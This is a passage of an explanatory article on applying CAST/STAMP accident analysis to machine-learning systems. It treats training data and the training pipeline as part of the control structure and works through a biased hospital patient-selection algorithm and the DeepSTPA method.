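# Training data and the training pipeline as parts of the control structure in CAST accident analysis

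## STAMP, CAST and the stages of machine learning

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for working out why an accident happened. Nancy Leveson of MIT based it on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her theory of accidents. Investigators draw a diagram of everyone and everything that helped keep the system safe, from regulators down to individual valves, and ask why each did not prevent the loss. They do this instead of looking for one broken part or one person to blame.

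Leveson had aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft in mind. Many systems now contain a component that learned its behaviour from data, which makes them harder to investigate. If engineers wrote the program that sent a wrong command, an investigator can find the faulty rule and trace it back to a requirement. A trained model usually has no such rule. Its behaviour came from examples, labels, a training run and some tests, so an explanation of a bad command has to go back through those. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed adding the stages of machine learning to the control structure diagram, so that an investigator can treat a biased label or a test that nobody ran like a wrong command. Most of them wrote for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a sister method for identifying possible accidents in advance, so their results need some adapting for CAST.

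### One control loop

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which sets out STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while controls keep its behaviour within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident means that those limits did not hold. This can happen without any part breaking, and the Mars Polar Lander is a recurring example. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs sent a false signal as the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface, according to Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018). Engineers knew that the legs would produce this noise, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements.

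The unit of analysis is a control loop. When a household thermostat controls a room's temperature, the room is the controlled process and the thermostat is the controller. The thermostat's process model consists of its stored values for the room's current temperature and the set temperature, perhaps with a few rules about how heating changes a room. Its control algorithm is the procedure for choosing what to do, which here is to start the heater when the stored current temperature is below the set temperature and stop it when they match. Starting the heater is a control action. A sensor returns the new temperature as feedback, which updates the process model. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, describes the process model as the controller's beliefs. That description fits a pilot better than a thermostat, but both have process models.

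Leveson says a controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe the process's state. In STAMP, the goal is a safety constraint to enforce. A thermostat with a broken sensor cannot meet the last condition, and will keep heating a hot room as long as its stored temperature stays low.

Leveson and Thomas also distinguish control from influence. In their handbook, control means making purposeful decisions to reach a goal, and usually supervising whatever is below the controller. A high-temperature signal may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the signal does not control the controller. Pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond, but they have no authority over it. Thomas, who wrote that chapter, is not very concerned about mistakes here, because if an analyst classifies a control action as feedback, the later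 search for feedback problems should find the same scenario. The distinction matters for training data because a dataset greatly influences a model, and some authors call it a controller for that reason, but it is far from obvious that a dataset makes decisions.

Control loops form a hierarchy. Air traffic control sits above the flight crew, the crew controls the aircraft's automation, and the automation controls the physical systems. The automation is therefore a controller of the systems below it and a controlled process for the crew above it. The diagram of all these loops is the control structure. A downward arrow in the diagram represents authority, but the commands may not be obeyed.

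### How a control action can be unsafe

A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context and in the worst surrounding conditions, it leads to a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can end in a loss. Leveson and Thomas list four ways for this to happen:

- The controller does not provide the action, and its absence leads to the hazard.
- The controller provides the action, and the action leads to the hazard.
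- The controller provides an action that might have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. This applies only to actions with a duration, such as braking.

They call the four categories "provably complete", with subdivisions for commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. If that is true, machine learning cannot add a fifth way for a command to be unsafe, and anything new about it must be in the reasons for the command.

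A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts. The table illustrates them with the handbook's example of an automatic brake on an airliner and with an invented case. In the invented case, which the rest of this section also uses, a camera on a train photographs the track, and a trained model orders a speed restriction wherever it detects a cracked rail.

| Part | Aircraft brake | Track inspection |
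|---|---|---|
| Source | The automatic braking controller | The trained model |
| Type | provides | does not provide |
| Control action | the brake command | a speed restriction |
| Context | during a normal takeoff | when the rail has a crack |
| Hazard | The aircraft slows after the speed at which its crew is committed to taking off | Trains cross a cracked rail at full speed |

The context of an unsafe control action has to state the true condition of the world. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing that the controller brakes "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", since the wrong belief is a cause of the action and belongs to a later step. For a learned component, "the model misses the crack because its labels were poor" makes the same mistake by mixing an unsafe action with its cause. An analyst who wants to include the labels in the analysis can list them among the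 reasons for the model's behaviour, or write a separate unsafe control action whose source is someone else, such as the person who accepted the labels.

### CAST's five steps, and how STPA differs

Leveson published a handbook for CAST in 2019, according to *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog post on accident analysis from Entropic Thoughts. The software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarizes the handbook in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, on Ecosyste.ms. CAST has five steps.

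1. Assemble the basic information. The investigators fix the boundary of the system, describe the loss and the hazard behind it, and state the constraint that would have prevented the hazard. They record the events without conclusions or blame, and look at the physical equipment: what protection it had, what failed, what was missing.
2. Model the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
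3. Examine each component of that structure to find out why it did not prevent the loss. This covers what it contributed, what its mental model was, and the context that made its behaviour look right at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication between controllers, a weak system for storing safety information, culture, economic pressure, or changes over the years.
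5. Recommend changes, give somebody responsibility for each, and set up feedback to learn whether they worked.

Most of the work is in the third step. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on CAST, the analyst records four things for every component: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the contextual reasons for them, and the flaws in its process model. Unsafe control actions appear in both methods. For the people in the diagram, this record is meant to take the place of blame. Henderson's summary treats phrases like "should have" and "if only" as signs of hindsight bias.

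In the four steps of STPA, the analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, models the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions that each controller could commit, and builds scenarios that explain how each action could occur. According to Thomas, CAST is for finding the inadequate control that caused a past accident, while STPA is for finding inadequate controls in a system. Leveson describes hazard analysis as investigating an accident before it occurs.

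STPA and CAST share a theory but differ greatly in what counts as a good answer. STPA works from the worst case, and its handbook tells analysts to list an unsafe control action even where the design includes a safeguard to catch it. CAST starts after the safeguards have failed, and investigators have to explain why those particular ones did. In the track example, an STPA analyst can write "the training photographs contain no snow" as a possible cause without having seen the photographs. A CAST investigator has to count the photographs that show snow and find some reason to think that their absence contributed to this derailment. Developers may not have kept the data, or may decline to hand it over. CAST investigators can therefore use a list of causes written for STPA as questions to put to the developers, but the list gives little evidence of how often any of those causes has produced an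 actual loss.

If an STPA analysis of the system exists, it should include the accident scenario. If it doesn't, or if it does and the accident happened anyway, Ecosyste.ms gives the possible explanations: the analysis missed the scenario, nobody put an effective control in place, or the system and its surroundings changed after it went into service.

### The causes STAMP already lists

Whether machine learning brings new kinds of cause depends on how much Leveson's existing list of causes covers. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson derives that list by going around the control loop and asking what can go wrong at each point.

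- Instructions or information from a higher level are wrong or missing. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq had a list of aircraft types that could not receive jam-resistant radio. The list omitted the Black Hawk helicopter, so the crews of two Black Hawks could not hear them, and the F-15s shot both down.
- The control algorithm does not enforce the safety constraint, because of flaws in its creation, because the process changed around it, or because somebody modified it incorrectly.
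- The process model is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect.
- Feedback is missing, late or inaccurate.
- The command is right, but the equipment or people below do not carry it out, or a disturbance arrives that no one provided for.
- Several controllers give conflicting commands, or each leaves a job to the other.

The entry on control algorithms bears most directly on machine learning. Leveson uses "algorithm" both for the procedures that engineers design for machines and for the procedures that people follow. She notes that human procedures develop through initial training, written instructions, and feedback and experimentation over time. A trained model runs on a computer like the engineers' procedures, but nobody designed it rule by rule, and its origins resemble those of human procedures. The phrase "flaws in creation" easily covers a bad training run, but it gives an investigator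 very little help in finding out what was bad about it.

Leveson and Thomas further divide flaws in the algorithm into wrong specifications, implementations that depart from the specification, and algorithms that were once adequate but became inadequate through change or degradation. The last kind is close to what machine-learning engineers call distribution shift, where a model receives inputs unlike the ones it learned from. *Engineering a Safer World* has older examples. Engineers reused the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 in the Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and they lost the rocket shortly after launch. Designers of implanted pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to put pacemakers in children. Leveson uses Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for cases like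 these, where one part of a system changes and the other parts do not change with it.

Leveson considers wrong process models the most common source of accidents in which no part has failed. She gives several reasons a model may fail to match reality. It may be wrong from the beginning because designers built it incorrectly or a person was poorly trained. Feedback may be missing or false, the controller may process correct feedback incorrectly, or the information may arrive too late. She adds a principle that applies to any test of a learned component: "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

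Leveson rejects the idea that an accident has a single root cause. She says that if the word "cause" is used, it should refer to an inadequate control structure. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified 130 factors. Under STAMP, the finding that "the data was biased" can therefore be true and still leave most of the analysis undone, because it must also cover the decisions of the people who chose the data, tested the trained model and allowed it into service.

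### The development side of the diagram

Leveson's general control structure, which she offers as typical of a regulated industry such as air transport, has two hierarchies side by side, one for development and one for operations. People new to CAST often picture only the system in use, with its operator, computer and machine. Legislatures are at the top of both hierarchies, followed by regulators, industry associations, insurers and courts, and then by company management. The operations hierarchy continues down through operations management to the human controllers, the automated controller and the physical process. The development hierarchy continues through project management to the people who design, build, document and test the product, and on to manufacturing.

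Development has commands and feedback, like any other part of the control structure. Management sends down safety policy, standards and resources. Project managers pass on safety standards, and designers give constraints and test requirements to the people who implement and check the components. Test reports, hazard analyses, reviews and progress reports come back up. Development and operations also exchange information. A manufacturer tells its customers what assumptions it made about the operating environment in its safety analysis, and the operators send back problem reports and incident records.

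In one of the book's cases, a Titan/Centaur rocket lost its Milstar satellite because of a typing error in a load tape, a file of values that the flight software used to work out its steering commands. Leveson classes the information on the tape as part of the software's process model. The error survived development because each group involved in testing and assurance thought that another group was testing the software with the actual tape, and none was. She therefore identifies a second wrong process model, that of the developers, who held false beliefs about their own testing. The theory covers the typing error, the missing test and the mistaken belief, though it makes no mention of machine learning. Training datasets can be far larger than the Milstar tape. An engineer can compare a load tape with its intended values line by line, but no list of intended values exists for a dataset of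 ten million photographs.

Others have drawn the development side in more detail for newer systems. Thomas's control structure for an autonomous vehicle includes an engineering team, test planners, safety engineers, trainers and people who review drives afterwards, with go/no-go decisions between some of them. *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling* (2026), an essay on AI risk that borrows its title from Leveson's book, redraws her diagram for AI agents. A research and development process produces the agent, a deployment and monitoring system then controls it, company leadership oversees both the process and the system, and society is above the companies. The essay shows research and development as a single box but notes that an analyst can break it down further. According to *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021), a study for the nuclear industry, the things CAST should uncover include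 wrong engineering assumptions and assessment methods that overlooked a common cause. Examining the development process is therefore ordinary work for CAST, and for a learned component that process is the training pipeline.

### The stages of the training pipeline

In machine learning, a computer searches for a rule that engineers would otherwise write by hand. Engineers choose a very flexible mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and the computer adjusts these values until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The pipeline is the sequence of work around this search. Its stages overlap, and teams often repeat earlier ones.

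The pipeline begins with data collection. For the track model, somebody decides which lines to photograph, with which camera, at what time of day and in what season. If all the photographs are taken in summer, the model will not be given images of snow until trains already depend on it. Developers of a large language model, which produces text, gather enormous amounts of writing from the web and other sources and use filters to decide what to keep.

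Labelling attaches the right answer to each example. An inspector marks the rail in a photograph as cracked or sound, following written instructions that may not cover hairline cracks. Inspectors disagree, get tired, and cost money, so teams often use existing records instead, such as whether a repair crew went out to that stretch of track. This is a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A model trained on it will predict repairs, which differ from cracks wherever the railway was short of crews. Language models need no labellers at first, because the next word in a text serves as the answer to predict. Later, people write sample answers or rate the model's answers.

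Training is the search itself. In the simplest case the computer looks for the parameters that make the average error over all the examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* with its index is one of the *n* photographs, *y* is its label, *f* is the model with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss function, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. (This "loss" is unrelated to the losses of STAMP.) The expression contains no term for a derailment. If a missed crack is worse than a false alarm, somebody has to build that into ℓ, and if hairline cracks matter, the examples have to include them with correct labels. Apart from choosing *f* and the settings of the search, people can shape what the model learns only through the data and the loss function.

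In evaluation, the team tests the model on examples that it kept out of training, and the result depends heavily on which examples and which score the team uses. If one photograph in a thousand shows a crack, a model that never reports a crack is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a team that looks only at overall accuracy will think it excellent. If the test photographs come from the same summer as the training photographs, the test cannot reveal the trouble with snow, however many photographs it includes.

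Releasing a model is, or should be, a decision in which someone compares the test results with a standard and sets where the model may operate and how confident it must be before it orders a speed restriction. That person may also arrange for someone to monitor the model in operation.

Fine-tuning comes after the main training, sometimes long after release. The team trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a new line or change a particular behaviour. For language models, this stage also turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, often using people's ratings as the training signal. Fine-tuning usually adjusts parameters that the rest of the model's behaviour also depends on, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

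Suppose the track model does not order a speed restriction for a cracked rail under snow, and a train derails. The unsafe control action is easy to identify, and STAMP already has a category for its cause, a flaw in the creation of the control algorithm. An investigator who stops there has said little more than that the model was wrong. To explain why it was wrong and why nobody caught the problem, the investigator has to find the earlier decisions, such as the choice to photograph the track in summer and the approval of a test set that also lacked snow. For each decision, the investigator has to ask who made it, what they believed about the data, and what feedback could have corrected that belief.

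When a learned component misbehaves, it is unclear whether all the upstream faults can be described as control faults. Some may have no controller behind them. For example, it may be that nobody decided to leave snow out of the training data and nobody was responsible for checking for it. CAST can still record a responsibility that nobody held, provided the investigator can say where in the control structure it belonged. Alternatively, every upstream fault may translate into something already on Leveson's 2012 list. New categories for data and training would then remind investigators where to look, but would not be new kinds of cause.

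## A CAST analysis of a biased patient-selection algorithm

Hospitals in the United States use commercial algorithms to identify patients who need extra care. One widely used algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. But Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, so the algorithm scored them too low and identified fewer of them for extra care. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the wrong quantity rather than written a faulty rule, so the case is a fair test of whether CAST can treat a training decision like a wrong command.

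Walsh and Schulker (2025) used CAST to analyse a biased patient-selection algorithm in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They are data scientists at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Because they used CAST itself, their results don't need to be adapted from STPA. The facts of the case come from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in the journal *Science*. The case is also listed as *Incident 124* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI.

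Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 incidents from that database, concentrating on AI systems that had caused tangible harm or come close to it. They found seven kinds of loss and fourteen hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, often because a moving machine came too close to something. Other common losses involved people's freedom, income or benefits, after software had helped to impose a sanction or withhold a benefit. They concluded that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the remedies may be. The database contains only reported incidents, so the review is a better guide to the range of harms than to their frequency.

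### What happened to the patients

"High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex needs more attention, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive and have few places. In the health system that Obermeyer's team studied, the algorithm gave every patient a risk score during the enrolment period. According to Walsh and Schulker's list of events, the system automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of the score and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.

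Obermeyer and colleagues describe the top threshold a little differently from the slides. Patients above it were "automatically identified for enrollment", but enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores, and on administrative conditions such as continuous insurance. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3 per cent of the observations. If the top 3 per cent had all been enrolled automatically, that figure would be at least 3 per cent, so the scores had less direct power over enrolment than the slides suggest.

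The researchers studied all primary care patients in risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White, which gave 11,929 and 88,080 patient-years of data. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more active chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia among Black patients.

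To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but a better algorithm would not necessarily produce the same share, because the simulation swapped patients by race and used each patient's actual count of illnesses, which no algorithm has in advance.

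The algorithm did not use race. Its inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, and its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Black patients in the top 5 per cent of scores cost $35,541 on average the following year, and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this difference, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately necessarily underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

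### Loss, hazard and constraint

Walsh and Schulker define the loss as loss of life or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the programme, and the constraint is that it must enrol them.

The evidence for the loss is indirect, because Obermeyer and colleagues did not count deaths or injuries among patients who missed a place. They used other clinical research to estimate that the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar corresponded to differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent. Those figures measure how much sicker the Black patients were at the same score, not how much the programme would have helped them, although many people in the field consider such programmes effective.

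The constraint is harder to accept. There was a shortage of places, which Walsh and Schulker list among the events, so even a perfect algorithm would leave out some high-risk patients and violate the constraint. The harm came from the order of patients in the queue. A constraint such as "the system must not pass over a patient in favour of a less sick one" would address that harm and let an investigator separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the budget. Race does not appear in the hazard or the constraint. Walsh and Schulker mention it only as the clue that led researchers to the hazard.

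### The claims in the control structure

The control structure has administrators, machine-learning engineers, the medical algorithm, doctors and the patient populations. The algorithm and the doctors enrol or release patients, the algorithm refers some patients to doctors, and the administrators approve or deny. The engineers control the algorithm through a control action called "training". The algorithm is therefore both the engineers' controlled process and a controller of patients, just as aircraft automation is controlled by the crew and controls the physical systems.

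The diagram also includes "historic claims", and its legend has only three categories: controller, feedback and control action. The claims are best read as feedback from the patients to the engineers, because they are not commands and are not among the controllers that Walsh and Schulker analyse.

That reading puts the training data on the path by which the engineers learned about the patients, so Leveson's existing questions about feedback apply to the data. The claims accurately recorded what care had cost, but they were poor feedback about how much care people needed, and the engineers received no other feedback about need. Their belief that cost could stand in for need is then a wrong process model.

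The diagram simplifies the data in two respects. First, Obermeyer and colleagues mention a national training set, so many of the claims used to train the algorithm came from people who were never patients at this hospital. Second, the algorithm also used each patient's claims from the previous year to calculate a score. Low past costs could therefore distort the scores both as training examples and as inputs when patients were being selected.

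### What each controller did, and why

For each controller, Walsh and Schulker record a safety responsibility, a role in the loss and the reasons for it.

| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | The model was a black box; they had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Machine-learning engineers | Selected the imperfect proxy | They knew little of the medical and social context; no better measure of need was available; they had no feedback from use |
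| Medical algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | It predicted future claims and not future needs |
| Doctors | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | The model assigned patients automatically; they trusted it; they showed a similar bias |

The algorithm's row is short because the engineers decided that it would predict claims. To explain that decision, an investigator has to look at the engineers' row, and then at the claims and the missing feedback.

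The evidence for why the doctors behaved as they did is weaker. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent when Obermeyer and colleagues simulated random enrolment among patients with similar scores. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference, so the doctors may have corrected none of it. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

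This result could arise if the doctors trusted the score, had a bias of their own, or were constrained by eligibility rules. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to interview the doctors or at least see what information they had on screen.

### The choice of label as an unsafe control action

Walsh and Schulker write that the engineers "selected proxy variable when proxy variable gave an imperfect measure of patient need". This includes an action and a context, but the context is too broad. Every proxy label is imperfect, so this wording would make them all unsafe.

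The missing condition comes out of some simple mathematics. Let *Y* be a patient's need, *Y′* the cost that stands in for it, and *X* everything the algorithm knows about the patient. Suppose that, after converting both to the same scale, cost equals need plus an error *S* that has nothing to do with *X*. Then the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] + \mathbb{E}[S]$$

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use this step in a proof about which inputs a model should have. The last term is the same for everybody, so ranking patients by predicted cost gives the same order as ranking them by predicted need. Cost could be a very noisy measure and, with enough data, still select the right patients. It goes wrong when the error depends on who the patient is. A full unsafe control action would therefore be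 something like this:

> The machine-learning engineers train the algorithm with next year's total cost as the label when some groups of patients use less care than others with the same need, so patients with complex needs miss out on places that go to less sick patients.

The source is the engineers, the type is "provides", and the control action is the training, with the label as part of the command. The context is that certain groups underuse essential medical services, which Walsh and Schulker observe in a note on their list of events. This was true whether or not anyone on the development team knew it. The engineers' beliefs about cost and their lack of medical knowledge belong among the causes.

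Writing the label this way makes it usable outside this investigation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that CAST investigators can start from the control structure and unsafe control actions of an earlier STPA. An STPA should also be able to start from those of an earlier CAST analysis. An analyst examining a new algorithm for allocating some other scarce service could replace "cost" and "care" with the local equivalents and check whether the context applies.

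### Changing the label and nothing else

Accident investigators can rarely test what would have happened if one decision had been different. Obermeyer and colleagues could do so approximately, because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and data on the patients' later health. They trained three new algorithms on a random two-thirds of the data, again without race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. The algorithms differed only in the label they predicted, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows what the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for under each algorithm.

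| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The other columns vary much less, so a developer who looked only at overall performance could have defended any of the three labels.

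This is strong evidence that the label contributed to the disparity. The patients, inputs and training method were the same, which rules out most rival explanations, such as a peculiar sample or a badly chosen type of model. The standard errors are about 0.3 percentage points, so chance is also a very unlikely explanation. The evidence for most causes in a CAST is much weaker, because the investigator infers them from documents and interviews. For example, the engineers may well have had "limited awareness of medical and social context", but no experiment supports this.

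The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis on a much larger sample of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

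Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, fitted two simple models to the 48,784 synthetic patient-years that Obermeyer's team had released. The models differed only in their label, which was cost for one and health for the other. Relative to White patients, both underpredicted how many illnesses Black patients had. The cost model's shortfall was 0.47 conditions per patient-year larger than the health model's (interval 0.35 to 0.58). The health model still had a shortfall of 0.13, so changing the label removed most of the gap but probably not all of it.

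There are limits to what these experiments establish.

- The test of fairness is the number of recorded chronic conditions, which is also the label of the winning model. Doctors can record an illness only in patients they see. If Black patients get less care, some of their illnesses go undiagnosed, and the health label would then carry a weaker form of the same bias. Modenesi and colleagues point out that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in the outcome itself. The laboratory results in the original study help a little here, although patients have to get a test before they have a result.
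- The label was not the only design choice that mattered. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept the cost label and took out some inputs, namely past costs and demographic details, which cut the number of predictors from 150 to 128. The smaller model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. Charles Manski, in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), quotes a guide by Obermeyer's group according to which an algorithm with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". That may be so, but the inputs clearly affect how biased it is.
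- Enrolment itself changes costs. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, found that the cost proxy wrongly marked 64 per cent of enrolled patients without high need as needy, against 37 per cent in the whole population. Closer supervision probably produces more bills. A model retrained on later claims would learn partly from its predecessor's selections. The effect on this particular case must be small, given how few patients were in the programme, and the error rates for patients outside it are almost the same as for everyone.

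The experiments also do not explain why the engineers chose cost as the label. They show how the label affected the ranking of patients, but an investigator still has to find out which people and circumstances led to that choice.

### Was a better measure available?

The analysis contradicts itself here. Walsh and Schulker explain the engineers' choice partly by saying that no better measure of medical need was available. But their second recommendation is to select a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions, which they also suggest using to monitor the programme.

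The measure seems to have been available all along. The claims contained diagnosis codes, and the manufacturer counted chronic conditions for 3.7 million people soon after the researchers contacted it. The existing training process also worked with the new label. The engineers may not have recognised any measure as better, or their customers may not have asked for one, but those reasons differ from unavailability and lead to different remedies.

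Obermeyer and colleagues offer a more convincing account of why cost looked right. Reducing costs was one of the programme's aims, claims data record cost well, and the rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The engineers therefore had favourable feedback about their model, but that feedback was based on cost, as the label was, so it could not have revealed the problem.

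This changes the recommendation. Giving the engineers a better measure solves the problem if they only lacked one. But if evaluators and buyers judge these products by how well they predict cost, a developer who switches to a health label will score worse on the industry's test (12.1 against 16.5 per cent of costs in the experiment above), so somebody also has to change the test.

### Flaws in the structure and the four recommendations

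In the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker identify three flaws in the control structure as a whole. The algorithm has a great deal of authority over decisions. Doctors, administrators and engineers lack feedback on how it performs in use. And the people with medical and social knowledge do not know how the model assigns scores, while the engineers who build it do not have that knowledge. They then make four recommendations:

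1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
2. Select a different label.
3. Collect and publish de-identified results of the algorithm's decisions, so that others can monitor trends by group.
4. Explore other ways to divide the work between people and the algorithm, such as having it advise doctors or audit their decisions.

The second has by far the most evidence. For the fourth, Walsh and Schulker sensibly warn that dividing the work differently helps only if the doctors do not share the algorithm's bias, and the enrolment figures give little reason for optimism. A doctor who chooses from a list already sorted by the score can do little for the patients near the bottom.

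The value of the third depends on what the hospital compares. A check of predicted against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Even a check against illness can fail if it uses only averages. When Modenesi and colleagues converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions, the average prediction nearly matched the observed average (1.35 against 1.36 per patient-year). But it was 0.78 too low in the sickest third of the records and too high in the rest. The choice of groups also matters, because a comparison by race alone would miss that their own cost-trained model overestimated women's illnesses by 0.73 conditions more than men's.

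The slides do not assign any of the four recommendations to anyone, although CAST's fifth step calls for it. This omission matters because the administrators and the engineers worked for different organisations.

### Upstream of the hospital

Walsh and Schulker draw the boundary of their control structure around the healthcare system and place the engineers inside it. The AI Incident Database names Optum, a health company in UnitedHealth Group, as the alleged developer, and an unnamed large academic hospital as the user. The hospital presumably bought the product under a contract, with a product description and some promise about what the score meant, but the diagram shows none of this. The hospital's administrators could approve or refuse the product but could not retrain it, so only the developer can carry out the recommendation with the best evidence.

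The analysis also leaves out whoever supplied the claims. It takes the historic claims as given, and the published study does not name the sources of the national training set. An investigator would want to know whether the suppliers described how use of care differed between groups of patients, and whether the developer asked about this. The suppliers may not have been responsible for describing these differences, in which case the finding is that nobody had that responsibility.

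The diagram does not show testing as an activity. It goes from training to approval to use, and it leaves out both the developer's own evaluation and the Society of Actuaries' comparison. The administrators' reason for approving the model was that it was a black box, but they could have asked for illness rates at each score by race without seeing inside it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by making that comparison on the health system's own records.

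Payers and regulators are absent too, although both had an interest in the outcome. The patients in the study were in risk-based contracts, under which a provider typically bears part of the financial risk of its patients' care. Such contracts would give a hospital its own reason to predict cost, which is the kind of economic pressure analysts look for in CAST's fourth step. New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared. In the letter, quoted by Government Technology, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. They also called the results unlawful in New York, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. If the law already forbade the outcome, a fuller CAST would have to include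 the departments in the control structure and find out what information they received about such algorithms before the study appeared.

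## DeepSTPA: the development of an emergency braking system drawn as control loops

In the hospital analysis, a single arrow marked "training" runs from the engineers to the algorithm and covers the choice of label, the search for parameters and any testing. In 2023, Qi and colleagues published DeepSTPA, a version of STPA that splits such an arrow into its parts. It draws the stages of a model's development as control loops and continues the diagram into the layers of the model itself. It is the most explicit proposal so far for extending the control structure over the whole life of a learned component. Because DeepSTPA is a method for finding accidents in advance, a CAST investigator has to start from an accident that has happened and work backward through the loops.

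### Two gaps in 31 papers

Qi and colleagues first surveyed how analysts had applied STPA to systems with learned components. They found 144 papers and narrowed them to 31. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

This is the first gap, and it seems to come from analysts' habits more than from a limit of the theory. *Engineering a Safer World* already has a development hierarchy, and Leveson writes that the same general causes apply at every level of the control structure, although their interpretation may differ. But an analyst who draws only the system in use has to treat the trained model as a finished controller. The analyst can then record that the model made a bad decision, but the control structure has no place to record why.

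The second gap is that the surveyed analyses treated a neural network as one box. The network is a chain of layers, each of which does a simple calculation on the numbers it receives and passes the results on. DeepSTPA gives the layers their own place in the diagram.

The interest in layers is older than DeepSTPA. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), by the same group, adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "none" to each part of a design. It covered both the interaction between people and the learned component and the component's internal structure, and it named STPA as the next method to try. This earlier work probably explains why some of DeepSTPA's examples look more like HAZOP deviations than like commands.

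### The braking agent

The example is an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Chae, Kang and colleagues built the agent for a car that meets one pedestrian on a straight urban road. Every tenth of a second, the agent chooses between no braking and three strengths of braking, based on the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps.

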